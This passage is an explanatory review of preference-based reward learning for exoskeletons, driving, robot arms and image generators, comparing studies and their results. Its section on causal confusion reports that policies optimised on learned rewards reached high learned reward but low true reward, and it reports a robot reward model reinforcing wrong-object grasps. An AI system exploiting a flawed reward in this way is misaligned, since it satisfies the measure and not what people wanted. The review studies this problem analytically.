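Three able-bodied people tested step lengths from a set of 15 between 8 and 18 cm. Each person completed 20 walking trials and compared each trial only with the one before, because people had trouble remembering more than two at once. Each person therefore made at most 19 comparisons. After each trial, the wearer could also ask for a longer or shorter step, and the algorithm recorded the suggestion as preferred to the gait just tried. In simulations on 100 artificial two-setting problems, such suggestions always sped up the search.

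To check its scores, each wearer then walked with the gaits that CoSpar scored highest, lowest and in the middle, in random order and without knowing which was which. All three wearers ranked them as CoSpar had predicted, which would happen by guessing only about once in 216 attempts. But telling the best gait from the worst is a fairly easy test, and it doesn't show that the best one beats similar gaits or the setting a technician would have picked. The wearers were also not the people Atalante was built for.

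One of the three wearers repeated the experiment with two settings at a time, first step length and step duration, then step length and step width. The libraries grew to 150 and 90 gaits, but the wearer again completed 20 trials for each pair, and the blind rankings again matched the predictions.

Larger searches soon become impractical, since ten values for each of six settings would make a million gaits. *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (Tucker, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by searching along one line through the space of settings at a time. In trials with people, preferences corresponded to objective measures of how dynamic the gait was, but the underlying scores differed from one wearer to another.

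More recent work still learns from one wearer at a time. *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (2026) rejects the alternative of training a Bradley-Terry network on many people's preferences because collecting the data would take too many resources.

### How an accurate reward can be wrong

A missing feature distorts the weights of the others, as the typeface did in the chart example. Features that always occur together also cause a problem.

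For example, suppose passengers prefer cars that keep their distance. In the recorded clips, cautious cars keep their distance and stay in the right-hand lane, while aggressive cars do neither. Every comparison then has the same feature difference, φ = (1, 1). A reward with weights of 0.8 for distance and 0.2 for lane predicts every choice correctly, and so does a reward with the weights swapped, even on held-out clips of the same kind.

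The difference appears only when an optimiser produces something new. The swapped reward gives 0.8 to tailgating in the right lane and 0.2 to keeping a distance in the left lane. Researchers call this causal confusion, meaning that the reward model has learned something that accompanies the preferred behaviour rather than the reason people prefer it.

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied the problem in benchmark tasks with a known true reward, which they used to label comparisons synthetically. They found that the problem could get worse when they added irrelevant features, put errors in the comparisons or hid part of the robot's situation from the reward model. The learned rewards made very few mistakes on held-out comparisons, but policies trained on those rewards earned high learned reward and low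 true reward. Optimisation had pushed the policies into situations that the comparisons didn't cover.

Active querying helps somewhat, because an algorithm that generates its own clips can vary lane and distance separately and have people compare the clips. This works only if both are on its list of features.

How much a wrong reward matters depends on the situation. Sadigh also studied a simulated autonomous car that uses a learned reward to predict a human driver's moves, and calculated how large an error in that reward could be before the two cars might collide. The limit was 0.11 during a lane change but only 0.025 at an intersection. Sadigh then used 100 comparisons to estimate how far the learned reward was from the person's real preferences, and settled on a bound of 0.1. An error that large would be safe in the lane change but could cause a collision at the intersection.

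Some recent systems don't use human raters. *SPLC* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) trains a robot to move through crowds using preference labels generated by fixed rules. A clip without a collision is preferred to one with a collision. Otherwise, the clip with more progress towards the goal is preferred, with a small adjustment for getting too close to pedestrians. These labels are consistent and take little effort to produce, but the designer still chooses the features, now in the labelling rules instead of the reward.

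### Asking which feature mattered

Basu and colleagues' remedy is to follow each comparison with a second question: which feature was most responsible for your choice? Their model assumes that a person is more likely to name a feature if it has a large weight and differs a lot between the clips:

P(feature f) ∝ exp(β × weight of f × difference in f)

This can resolve the lane example. Another comparison of the same kind would leave the two possible rewards exactly as likely as before. Suppose instead that the passenger says distance was the reason. With β at 2.5, the value used in most of the team's simulations, a person whose weights are 0.8 for distance and 0.2 for lane would give this answer 82% of the time, and a person with the weights swapped would give it 18%. This one answer therefore moves the odds from even to more than four to one in favor of the reward that gives distance more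 weight.

In simulations with 20 different sets of true weights, asking the extra question led to the right reward faster, even when the simulated users made mistakes. The team then tested it on ten students with driving experience. Each student answered 20 questions with the comparison alone and 20 with the reason added, and the software fitted a reward to each set. The students then compared the driving that each reward produced in ten new traffic situations, and preferred the car trained with reasons 74% of the time.

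This is good evidence by the standards of the field, because people judged the optimised behaviour and not just the predictions. However, the students provided up to twice as many answers with the richer questions, so the gain per minute of their time is smaller than the 74% suggests.

A small pilot found that people's comparisons were also much more consistent when they had to give a reason. To make the reasons informative, the software had chosen pairs that differed in only a few features, and Basu and colleagues suggest that such pairs may be easier to judge. The participants themselves thought that naming a feature helped them compare.

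The method can't recover a missing feature, because people can only choose from the list. They must also be able to understand the features, which rules out most of those a neural network learns from raw video.

### Training on reasons as well as choices

Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) use reasons differently in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. People compared 350 pairs of clips of a simulated off-road robot and ticked one or more reasons for each choice, such as safe clearance, a shorter path or smoothness. A neural network learned to predict both the choice and the reasons from the same internal representation. The researchers hope that predicting the reasons will steer the network towards the qualities people had in mind.

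The robot then trained on the ordinary task reward plus a small multiple of the learned one. Three annotators compared the resulting paths without knowing which method produced them. The table gives the share of runs that reached the goal without a collision, and how often the annotators preferred each version. "Smoothing" is a penalty on large rewards and on sudden changes in reward.

| What the reward model trained on | Success, multiple 0.1 | Preferred, multiple 0.1 | Success, multiple 0.2 | Preferred, multiple 0.2 |
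|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 66.7% | 33.1% | 65.0% | 23.1% |
| Choices and reasons | 73.3% | 65.4% | 68.3% | 66.6% |
| Choices and smoothing | 75.0% | 68.3% | 81.7% | 81.8% |
| Choices, reasons and smoothing | 78.3% | 67.2% | 73.3% | 80.0% |

Adding reasons to the choices clearly worked better than using choices alone. But smoothing, which requires no extra work from anyone, helped at least as much, and adding reasons to it made almost no difference to what the annotators preferred. Nayak and colleagues acknowledge that smoothing is a strong alternative. The reasons may have helped partly by keeping the network from overfitting 350 comparisons, which a simple penalty can also do. Three annotators and one simulated task are too few to establish whether the network learns anything more specific from reasons.

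### Showing groups of behaviours

The next remedy changes what the person sees. *Interactive Reward Tuning*, by Shi, Zhu and colleagues, starts from a reward whose terms an expert has written but whose weights are unknown. The software trains a policy that can act on any set of weights, samples many behaviours from it and plots them on a map with similar movements close together. The user selects a cluster, watches sample videos from it and sees which weights produced it.

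In the demonstration, a two-legged robot has to do the splits. The reward has four terms: the angle between the thighs, closeness to the ground, straight legs and a straight torso. In one cluster of behaviours, the reward puts heavy weight on straightness, and the robots stay rigid and fall over. The robots in another cluster do better, but some tip over at the end. The user spots this in the videos, filters out every run in which the torso ends up on the ground, and then narrows down the weights.

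A display like this could reveal that the list of features is incomplete, since a person looking at a whole cluster may notice a fault that no term describes. But the software can't add a term for that fault, because it can only change the weights of existing terms.

The evaluation used simulated users, who searched for a target among 200 random points on a flat map. Success meant ending up close to the target. After about 15 queries, the group method scored 0.954 out of 1 against 0.929 for pairwise comparison under one model of human error, and 0.972 against 0.904 under another. The gains were modest, and the simulation assumed that the map reflects real similarity and that users can judge a cluster's average quality. The ten experts who later taught Hopper by comparing groups of clips are better evidence that people can work this way.

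### Pooling people with similar tastes

If each person can give only a few answers, another option is to add answers from people who seem to agree with them. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, from July 2026, does this with a method called PREC, which aims for a handful of controllers, partly for regulatory reasons. The United States classes powered leg exoskeletons for medical use as devices that need software validation and clinical evaluation, and a manufacturer can't realistically do that for a separate controller for every wearer. A single controller for everyone would be easier to approve but would ignore minority preferences.

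It first trains a network on everyone's recorded movements, without any labels, to predict how the robot's state will change from one moment to the next. It then alternates between assigning each user to the reward model that best explains their labels and refitting each reward model to its users' labels. The refitting also gives a small weight to labels from users outside the group, so that a group with only two or three members doesn't overfit. Finally, each group gets its own policy.

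The experiments had 30 users, each with 50 or 100 labels, on four simulated robots. When PREC sorted the users into five groups, it scored 0.54 on a standard measure of group separation with a maximum of 1. The best alternative scored 0.27. With two groups, PREC's lead shrank to 0.64 against 0.62. Policies for three or five groups satisfied users better than a single shared policy or 30 individual ones, both on average and among the least satisfied 30%. This pattern mostly held when the researchers corrupted some of the labels.

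All 30 users were simulated. Each had a hidden set of weights on three features, such as stability, energy use and regularity of gait, and rated a clip "good" if its weighted score exceeded 0.5. The users rated clips rather than comparing them, and all had the same threshold. Real people's thresholds may differ, so PREC might group lenient raters together as if they shared a taste.

Pooling users' answers helps when there are too few, but it doesn't by itself prevent causal confusion. PREC's network takes the robot's full state as input, which removes the risk of a missing feature. If every user's clips contain the same accidental link, though, such as cautious cars always staying in the right lane, adding more users won't remove it.

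## Reward models for real robot arms

A robot arm in a kitchen may have to open drawers, fold towels and pour drinks. The learned rewards for driving, walking and Atari each covered one activity, so every new task needed new comparisons. For real arms, researchers have largely moved to vision-language models, which take both images and text and can score a video of almost any manipulation task. Very few of their training labels come from people comparing two attempts.

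### One reward for each task

*FDPP* (Chen, Jha and colleagues, 2025) used the older approach on simulated arms. It started with diffusion policies that had already learned their tasks by imitating human demonstrations. A diffusion policy is a controller that produces a short sequence of movements by gradually removing noise from random numbers, much as image generators do with pixels. For each new preference, a person labelled 1,024 pairs of moments, and the team then trained the controller by RLHF with a KL penalty.

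In one task, the controller pushed a T-shaped block to a target, and the new preference was to keep the pusher out of one corner. Runs that avoided the corner rose from 0% to 100%, but the detour doubled the length of the runs, and task success fell from 98% to 90%. When the KL penalty was too weak, the controller followed the new preference but became much worse at the task. In a stacking task, a preference for centred blocks cut the final offset from 3.9 to 0.9 cm, and success rose from 88% to 92%.

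Learning these three preferences took about 3,000 labels, and none of the resulting rewards helps with opening a drawer. The stacking rewards also relied on block positions supplied by the simulator, but a real arm usually has only camera images. A small network trained on images of one table tends to overfit to that table.

A vision-language model has learned what drawers and towels look like from huge collections of images and text. It takes the task as a sentence, so the same model can score videos of different tasks, such as "open the drawer" and "fold the towel". Its scores for robot videos are often unreliable without further training, so researchers fine-tune it on robot videos with known scores.

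### Where the labels come from

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model, to score videos of whole attempts from 1 (no progress) to 5 (perfect). The 45,072 training examples come from a sample of Open X-Embodiment, a pool of about a million demonstrations on 22 kinds of robot, and from RoboArena, a project in which people test robot policies and score each attempt from 0 to 100.

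Nearly all the demonstrations succeed, so a model trained on them alone could learn to answer 5 every time. The team turned successes into failures in two ways. They used language models to write new instructions for the existing videos, so that a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failed attempt at cleaning the pot. They also cut videos off early. An automatic check then discarded labels that did not fit the scoring rules.

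Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, started from the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL and used about 1.06 million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, along with videos of people. In a successful demonstration, each frame's progress label is the fraction of the task time that has passed, so the frame halfway through gets 0.5. Failed attempts have no such label, because a robot may lift a cup, drop it and pick it up again. But it is safe to say that a successful attempt is better than a failed one. Robometer therefore also trains on comparisons, which software builds in three ways:

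- It pairs two attempts at the same task, and prefers the one that succeeded or got further.
- It pairs attempts at two different tasks, and prefers the one that matches the instruction.
- It pairs a successful video with a copy that runs partly backwards, and prefers the original.

| Kind of label | RoboReward | Robometer |
|---|---|---|
| New human comparisons | None | None |
| Recorded success | Demonstrations score 5 | Demonstrations end at full progress and beat failures |
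| Human progress scores | RoboArena scores, converted to 1–5 | RoboArena scores, used to rank pairs of attempts |
| Automatic relabelling | Changed instructions, shortened videos | Mismatched instructions, reversed videos, RoboReward's relabelled examples |

Robometer also differs from the usual way of learning from comparisons, which gives each video a separate Bradley-Terry score. It takes both videos as input and predicts the winner directly. The reward later used to train a robot is the progress estimate for a single video, and the comparisons only help train the network that produces this estimate.

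### Accuracy on unfamiliar robots

To test Robometer on new robots and scenes, researchers at three universities recorded successful, mediocre and failed attempts with six kinds of body, including human hands. Robometer's training data didn't include three of the six. Liang and colleagues give the number of recordings as 976 in one place and 571 in another. They measured accuracy with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs a model puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. Random scores would average 0, and a perfect ranking would get 1.

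| Model | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.47 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.50 |
| Robometer, progress labels only | 0.31 |
| Robometer, with automatic comparisons added | 0.54 |
| Robometer, with failed attempts added as well | 0.64 |
| Same training, smaller network in place of Qwen3-VL | 0.01 |

If there are no ties, 0.64 means that 82% of pairs are in the right order. Replacing Qwen3-VL had by far the largest effect. The replacement had only 500 million parameters, which may explain part of the drop. It had image and text features from other pretrained networks, but these were evidently not enough without a model that had learned to connect images and text.

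Comparisons also helped a great deal, even before the team added real failures. Because software had decided every winner, this is evidence for comparison as a training format but tells us little about human taste. Of the three kinds of pair, the reversed videos mattered most. Removing them lowered tau from 0.64 to 0.48.

Lee and colleagues built a separate test, RoboRewardBench, from 2,831 attempts with human-checked labels. They ran 22 models on it. All but their own date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking is out of date as a guide to the best general-purpose models. The table shows some of the results. Error is the average distance from the correct score on the five-point scale, so lower is better.

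| Model | Rank | Error, all attempts | Error, RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 1 | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2 | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 4 | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 5 | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, not fine-tuned | 7 | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 11 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B, not fine-tuned | 16 | 1.032 | 0.929 |

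The RoboArena column is more informative because its 1,000 attempts are real successes and failures scored by people. Much of the rest of the test consists of relabelled and shortened videos, made in the same way as RoboReward's training data. On the RoboArena attempts, fine-tuning improved the 8B model only from 0.847 to 0.768.

Another experiment supports this. When the team trained the 4B model without the manufactured failures, its overall error rose from 0.845 to 1.450, but its RoboArena error changed little, from 0.806 to 0.797. The manufactured failures taught the model to recognise failures of the same kind across many robots, but did not make it better at judging natural failures on the only type of robot for which the test included them.

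### Whether better scores make better robots

Lee and colleagues used three simulated arm tasks to test whether a reward model's accuracy affects how well a policy learns from it. They took reward models at different stages of training, measured each one's error, and ran reinforcement learning with each until the policy stopped improving. More accurate reward models produced more successful policies, with a correlation of 0.83. They also found that a learned progress score worked better than a learned success-or-failure score, and that five levels of progress worked as well as a continuous scale.

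They then trained a real arm on two tasks that the reward models had not seen. Each success rate comes from 20 trials.

| Reward during training | Put toy monkey on towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Person marking success or failure | 75% | 90% |

Training with the more accurate reward model again gave better results, but two models and two tasks are too few to establish a trend. The best rewards still came from a person who watched each attempt and marked whether it had worked.

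Liang and colleagues compared Robometer with the smaller RoboReward 4B on a different arm, also with 20 trials per result. The first task was to lift a bowl out of a dish rack and put it on the table. The starting policy succeeded 20% of the time. After at most 45 minutes of training, it reached 85% with Robometer and 55% with RoboReward. The second task was to put corn in a pot and then put the lid on. Robometer raised success from 20% to 70%, and RoboReward left it at 20%. RoboReward often gave the highest score when the arm had picked up the wrong object. This score ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake.

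*Large Reward Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) found much smaller gains in an independent test. It used several reward models to further train the same simulated policy, which had learned by imitation and succeeded 55.6% of the time. Robometer raised this to 57.4%, RoboReward 8B lowered it to 53.4%, and the paper's own model raised it to 58.9%. Even the simulator's true reward raised it only to 60.7%, so there was little room to improve. Each figure comes from one training run and varied by one to three points between evaluations. The test also put RoboReward at a disadvantage, because it had learned to score complete attempts but had to supply a reward every ten steps.

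Wu and colleagues trained their own reward model without human scores. It learned from the order of frames in demonstration videos, on the assumption that later frames are closer to the goal. They used it on real arms to choose which of its own attempts a policy should imitate, and tested the result 60 times on each of four tasks.

| Task | Imitation of demonstrations | Attempts chosen by unmodified Qwen3-VL | Attempts chosen by the fine-tuned model |
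|---|---|---|---|
| Toy giraffe into bowl | 38% | 45% | 57% |
| Can onto cube | 43% | 32% | 55% |
| Open drawer | 47% | 18% | 62% |
| Tissue out of box | 8% | 95% | 88% |

Pretrained vision without fine-tuning produced the best result on the tissue task but made the policy worse on two others. Fine-tuning, which used only the order of video frames, made the improvement reliable.

### Asking people what was better about it

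*Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) uses human comparisons to capture differences that recorded success and elapsed time miss, such as whether a plate is set down gently or lands with a bang. An annotator watches two full attempts side by side and picks the better one separately for each of several qualities, such as speed, carefulness and hygiene. The researchers chose these qualities in advance for three of the four tasks. For the fourth, plating toast with a spatula, annotators named the qualities themselves and used 41 different labels.

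The reward model is another fine-tuned Qwen model. Its inputs are the video and the name of a quality, and training fits a separate Bradley-Terry score for each quality.

The policy then trains on all the recorded attempts, good and bad, with each attempt's scores written into the instructions. It learns what both fast, careless attempts and slow, careful ones look like. At test time, the user asks for high scores on every quality.

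This method needs only a word for each quality, and the network learns from comparisons what that word refers to in the video. The feature-based rewards for driving instead need code to measure each quality.

The team collected between 239 and 325 pairs of attempts per task, usually with several judgments for each pair, but did not report how many people made the judgments. Each success rate below comes from 20 trials on a real arm.

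| Method | Set table | Plate toast | Fold shorts | Cube into chosen bowl | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of demonstrations | 68% | 15% | 10% | 33% | 31% |
| Imitation, with successful attempts added | 65% | 30% | 25% | 29% | 37% |
| One overall preference, same pairs | 64% | 0% | 25% | 43% | 33% |
| One overall preference, more pairs | 77% | 10% | 30% | 19% | 34% |
| Separate preferences for each quality | 94% | 70% | 55% | 81% | 75% |

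Asking annotators the usual question, "which is better overall?", worked no better than adding successful attempts to the demonstrations. Torne and colleagues attribute this to the question's ambiguity. If one robot picks up the toast with its gripper and another uses the spatula but drops it, annotators have no obvious way to choose, so their answers become noisy.

The cube task favors the new method because it tests whether a user can choose the bowl at test time, and the baselines placed the cube almost at random. Without this task, the gap is still wide, with averages of 73% for separate preferences and 40% for imitation with successful attempts added.

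Some of that gap comes from how the policy uses the scores. In a simulated task that required the arm to sort two objects in the right order without dropping them, the full method succeeded 84% of the time. When the team averaged the scores into one number and used it to weight the training examples, success fell to 18%. Using a single overall preference achieved 79% in that task, while imitation with successes added achieved only 9% because the data contained few complete successes to imitate.

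### Taking over the controls as a preference

A person supervising a robot also expresses preferences by stepping in. In *OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026), an operator watched a real arm as it learned and took over with a hand controller when it was about to do something wrong. The operator doesn't have to answer any questions, because each intervention gives a comparison in which the operator's movement is better than the one the policy had proposed in that situation.

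The policy learns mainly from a success reward, which an image classifier supplies. The interventions add a second term to minimise:

gate × (distance to the operator's movement − distance to the rejected movement)

This pulls the policy towards the operator's movement and away from the one it was about to make. The gate is a number between 0 and 1 that controls how strong the pull is. Its target is σ(Q(operator) − Q(policy)), where Q is the policy's estimate of how much reward will follow a movement. If Q is 1.1 higher for the operator's movement, the target is 0.75. As the policy's movements improve, the gate value falls and the policy relies less on old corrections.

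The table compares this with three other uses of interventions. Mo and colleagues did not report the number of operators or test trials.

| Task | Imitation only | Success reward, interventions as extra data | Success reward plus imitation of interventions | Success reward plus preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a bell | 64% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Push a ball | 26% | 36% | 46% | 70% |
| Move a sandbag | 12% | 16% | 66% | 68% |

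The gains over imitation alone are between 36 and 56 percentage points. On the bell and sandbag tasks, however, imitating the interventions alongside the success reward works almost as well as treating them as preferences. The preference version is clearly better only on the ball task.

The preference version also depends less on the quality of the operator's guidance. When the operator only steered the arm away from danger, without showing it a good way to continue, the success rate on the sandbag task fell from 68% to 52% for the preference version and from 66% to 30% for the imitation version.

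Preferences were not enough by themselves. Without the success reward, the same method pressed the bell only 34% of the time.

### When preferences are worth collecting

There is a good case that human preferences add little when a task has a clear end state, such as ringing a bell. A policy trained on a success reward, with interventions treated as ordinary data, pressed the bell 98% of the time. In the RoboReward experiment, the best reward came from a person marking success or failure. Pretrained models can do some of this marking. In a test by Wu and colleagues, Qwen3-VL judged whether a task was complete with 69.2% accuracy before fine-tuning and 69.4% after.

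Most progress toward general rewards for robot arms comes from pretrained vision-language models, combined with labels derived from recorded success and the order of video frames. RoboArena's human scores contributed to RoboReward and Robometer, but they measure how much of a task a robot completed, so they are closer to grades than to personal preferences.

A clear end state doesn't show how the robot got there. In the table-setting task, policies trained on success alone put the plates in the right places but often dropped them. In the bell task, the policy trained without preferences tended to rush in from the side, where it could knock the bell over, while the one trained with preferences came down from above. Cameras also miss some of what matters for safety. Liang and colleagues warn that Robometer can't detect contact forces or an unstable grip until something visibly goes wrong.

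Preferences can also give credit for partial progress when complete successes are rare, as in the simulated sorting task. This is a weaker reason to collect them from people, because shortened videos and automatic comparisons can supply much of the same information with little human effort. The better reasons are to capture how a robot performs a task and whether it does so safely, which records of success don't show. The evidence for these benefits is still mostly success rates and example videos, since none of these teams asked people to compare the finished robots' behaviour without knowing which method had produced it.

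## Predicting which generated image people prefer

Many different pictures fit a request like "a lighthouse in a storm, oil painting", and people choose among them partly by taste. No program or bystander can check the result the way they could check whether a robot has opened a drawer. Image generators therefore depend on human comparisons more than robot arms do, and researchers have collected millions of these comparisons.

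### From a prompt to a score

A generator produces two or more images from a user's text prompt, and a person picks the best one or ranks them all. An image reward model learns from these comparisons with the usual logistic loss. It takes the prompt and one image as input and returns a single score.

The network is usually a pretrained one. CLIP, the most common early choice, has one encoder for text and another for images. Each turns its input into a list of numbers, and pretraining on captioned pictures made the two lists similar when the caption suits the picture. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, built a reward model called PickScore by continuing to train CLIP on people's choices. Its score is

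s(prompt, image) = T × (text numbers · image numbers)

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products, and T is a learned scale factor. Before this extra training, the score measures how well the image fits the prompt. Afterwards it also reflects which of two fitting images people like better. Ties count as half a vote each, as they did in the 2017 robot experiments.

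### Who made the choices

For *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) recruited raters through a professional annotation company and trained them with written criteria. The raters scored each image for its match to the prompt, its fidelity and its harmlessness, and then ranked the 4 to 9 images that shared a prompt. Inspectors checked every annotation and sent invalid ones back. After two months, the team had collected 136,892 comparisons for 8,878 prompts.

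ImageReward correctly predicted 65.1% of held-out comparisons, against 54.8% for unmodified CLIP and the 50% expected from guessing. Two annotators made the same choice only 65.3% of the time. Two of the researchers agreed 71.2% of the time, and the contractors who compared InstructGPT's answers agreed about 73% of the time.

The rate at which raters agree doesn't determine exactly how accurate a reward model can be. If raters split about 78:22 on every pair, two of them would agree about 65% of the time, and a model that always picked the majority's favourite would be right 78% of the time. Raters could also agree 65% of the time by being unanimous on some pairs and choosing at random on the rest, in which case no model could be right more than 65% of the time. ImageReward may therefore be close to the highest possible accuracy or well short of it.

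Accuracy rose slowly with more comparisons, from 63.1% with 1,000 training prompts to 65.1% with 8,000. Replacing the pretrained network, BLIP, with CLIP lowered accuracy by about as much as the extra prompts had raised it.

PickScore's raters were people who wanted images and wrote their own prompts in a free web app. The app showed them two images at a time and replaced the rejected one with a new image. The training set has 583,747 examples from 4,375 users. Kirstain and colleagues banned users who judged unreasonably fast or ran several copies of the app at once. In a pilot, allowing ties improved engagement and rater agreement.

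PickScore predicted which image users preferred with 70.5% accuracy. Friends and colleagues of the researchers, whom the paper calls experts, scored 68.0%, and random guesses scored 56.8% because ties earn half credit. Kirstain and colleagues call PickScore's performance superhuman, but the experts had not written the prompts and didn't know what the users had in mind. The test had only 500 examples, so the 2.5-point gap could be chance.

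The Human Preference Score (HPS) series gathered images from a wider range of sources. For *Human Preference Score v2* (2023), raters compared the outputs of several generators, with a real photograph added for some prompts. Raters agreed less often when two generators were of similar quality. HPSv3 (2025) replaced CLIP with a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model, and its dataset has 1.17 million comparisons.

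### Why accuracy depends on the test

*DiT-Reward* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) lists the accuracy of these models on four sets of human comparisons. The aesthetic predictor in the table rates how attractive an image is and ignores the prompt.

| Model | HPSv2 test | Pick-a-Pic test | HPSv3 test | ImageReward test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, not fine-tuned | 65.1% | 60.8% | 48.6% | 57.1% |
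| Aesthetic predictor | 76.8% | 56.8% | 59.9% | 57.4% |
| ImageReward | 74.0% | 61.1% | 58.6% | 65.1% |
| PickScore | 79.8% | 70.5% | 65.6% | 61.6% |
| HPSv2 | 83.3% | 63.8% | 65.3% | 65.7% |
| HPSv3 | 85.4% | 65.1% | 76.9% | 66.8% |
| DiT-Reward | 85.6% | 66.7% | 77.6% | 67.0% |

HPSv2 scored 83.3% on its own test and PickScore scored 70.5% on Pick-a-Pic, but these scores don't show which is the better predictor because the tests differ. The aesthetic predictor gets 76.8% on the HPSv2 test without reading the prompt, so many of those pairs must contain one plainly better-looking picture. On Pick-a-Pic, it does no better than chance. Users of that app often choose between two similar images from similar generators, and their choice depends more on what they asked for.

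PickScore is still the most accurate model at predicting the choices of Pick-a-Pic users, whose comparisons it was trained on, even though HPSv3 was trained on far more data, including a sample from Pick-a-Pic. This suggests that a reward model partly learns the habits of its particular raters and the kinds of image they saw.

Comparing image generators is easier than predicting individual choices, because errors on single images average out. ImageReward ranked six generators in the same order as the researchers did. The rank correlation with the researchers' ranking was 0.60 for CLIP and 0.09 for the Fréchet Inception Distance, a standard measure of how closely a set of generated images resembles real ones.

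A predictor with modest accuracy can also be good enough to choose images. Kirstain and colleagues generated many candidates per prompt by varying the starting noise and adding stock phrases such as "award-winning". People preferred PickScore's pick to the generator's ordinary output 71.4% of the time. The stock phrases may explain some of that preference, but people also preferred PickScore's picks to CLIP's 71.3% of the time.

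### Five million votes

Arena runs a public leaderboard where people submit prompts and vote between images without knowing which generators made them. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) uses about 5 million comparisons from these votes, cast between April 2025 and June 2026 on images from more than 100 generators. This dataset is more than 35 times the size of ImageReward's.

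The reward model starts from Qwen3.6-27B, a vision-language model with about 27 billion parameters. A special marker follows the prompt and image, and one linear layer converts the network's activations at that marker into a score. The model trains on each vote only once. Training also slightly changes each image's colours and adds faint noise, so that the score depends less on such details.

Anyone can vote on the site, so data quality is a concern. The team removed careless voters and low-quality prompts before training, but the paper doesn't give the criteria for carelessness. A strict filter could also remove people who decide quickly or have unusual taste.

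Ban and colleagues measured the value of more votes by using reward models from four stages of training to improve the same image generator. Gemini 3.5 Flash, an AI model, then compared the resulting images with the original generator's.

| Votes used to train the reward model | Improved generator's win rate |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 53.7% |
| 100,000 | 60.7% |
| 500,000 | 61.1% |
| 5.6 million | 64.2% |

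The first tenfold increase added 7 percentage points, and the next 56-fold increase added 3.5. These figures come from single training runs and an AI judge, so the small difference between the results at 100,000 and 500,000 votes means little. They still suggest that a team with 100,000 good comparisons can get much of the benefit.

### Using the generator's own representations

To draw a convincing hand, a generator must have learned something about what hands look like. Yang and colleagues tested whether this knowledge could also help judge images. Their reward model, DiT-Reward, reuses Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, an 8-billion-parameter image generator that works by diffusion. It scores an image in four steps:

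1. It compresses the image into the format in which the generator works.
2. It adds a very small amount of noise, because the generator learned from noisy images and not finished ones.
3. It runs the result and the prompt through the generator's network, and averages the internal numbers over the whole image at four of the 38 layers.
4. A small extra network turns those averages into one score.

When trained on the same mix of data as HPSv3, DiT-Reward was more accurate on all four tests in the table above, but only by 0.2 to 1.6 points. The method still predicted preferences when the team left the generator unchanged and trained only the small extra network, which is a stronger sign that the generator already holds useful information. Features from the middle and later layers worked best, and larger generators gave better results.

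DiT-Reward is also 1.65 times as fast as HPSv3 when the images come from a generator that uses the same compressed format, because it can score them without first turning them into pixels. Generators trained with HPSv3 as the reward matched prompts somewhat better than those trained with DiT-Reward. Yang and colleagues suggest that a generator captures more about structure, while a vision-language model is better at following text.

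### What preference training erodes

Even HPSv3 is bad at checking what an image contains. In *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave reward models one image and two captions, only one of them correct. The captions differed in details such as which object was on the left, how many objects there were or which one was red. The models judged both captions against the same image, so its beauty could not affect the answer.

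| Model | Correct caption | Preferred image, ImageReward test |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 63.8% | 61.6% |
| ImageReward | 68.5% | 65.1% |
| HPSv3 | 76.5% | 66.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, from which HPSv3 started | 89.4% | 56.6% |

Training on preferences made the Qwen model 10 points better at predicting people's choices and 13 points worse at reading images. Su and colleagues tried changing fewer of the model's weights and blending its old and new weights, but neither method preserved enough of the original ability.

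The cause lies in the comparisons. The score can be split into a part a that depends only on the image and a part m that depends on how well the image matches the prompt:

r(image, prompt) = a(image) + m(image, prompt)

In an ordinary comparison, the prompt stays the same and the images differ, so the model can often predict the winner from a alone. If the image stays the same and the captions differ, a cancels out:

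r(image, correct) − r(image, wrong) = m(image, correct) − m(image, wrong)

The loss on such a pair can be reduced only by improving m. Su and colleagues made about 37,000 of these pairs from existing visual question sets, with no new human labels, and mixed them with ImageReward's human comparisons. A 2-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the mixture chose the correct caption 85.3% of the time, compared with 78.4% when trained on the human comparisons alone.

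Its accuracy on human preferences was 66.3% either way, so the standard preference test did not show a large improvement in the model's ability to check whether an image matches its prompt. The improvement appeared when the team used the model to choose the best of 50 images for prompts about objects, counts and positions. With one generator, 78.1% of the chosen images were correct, compared with 75.7% for the next-best reward model.

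### Whether written reasons help

A vision-language model can also write out its reasoning before it judges an image. This might help the model detect a missing object, but it takes much longer than computing a single score.

Su and colleagues tested one such model, UnifiedReward-Think, and found it only 53.6% accurate on ImageReward's comparisons, below unmodified CLIP. However, they had it rate images one at a time, which put it at a disadvantage because it had been trained to compare two images side by side. The result shows that the model is awkward to use for scoring single images, but it doesn't show that reasoning makes judgments worse.

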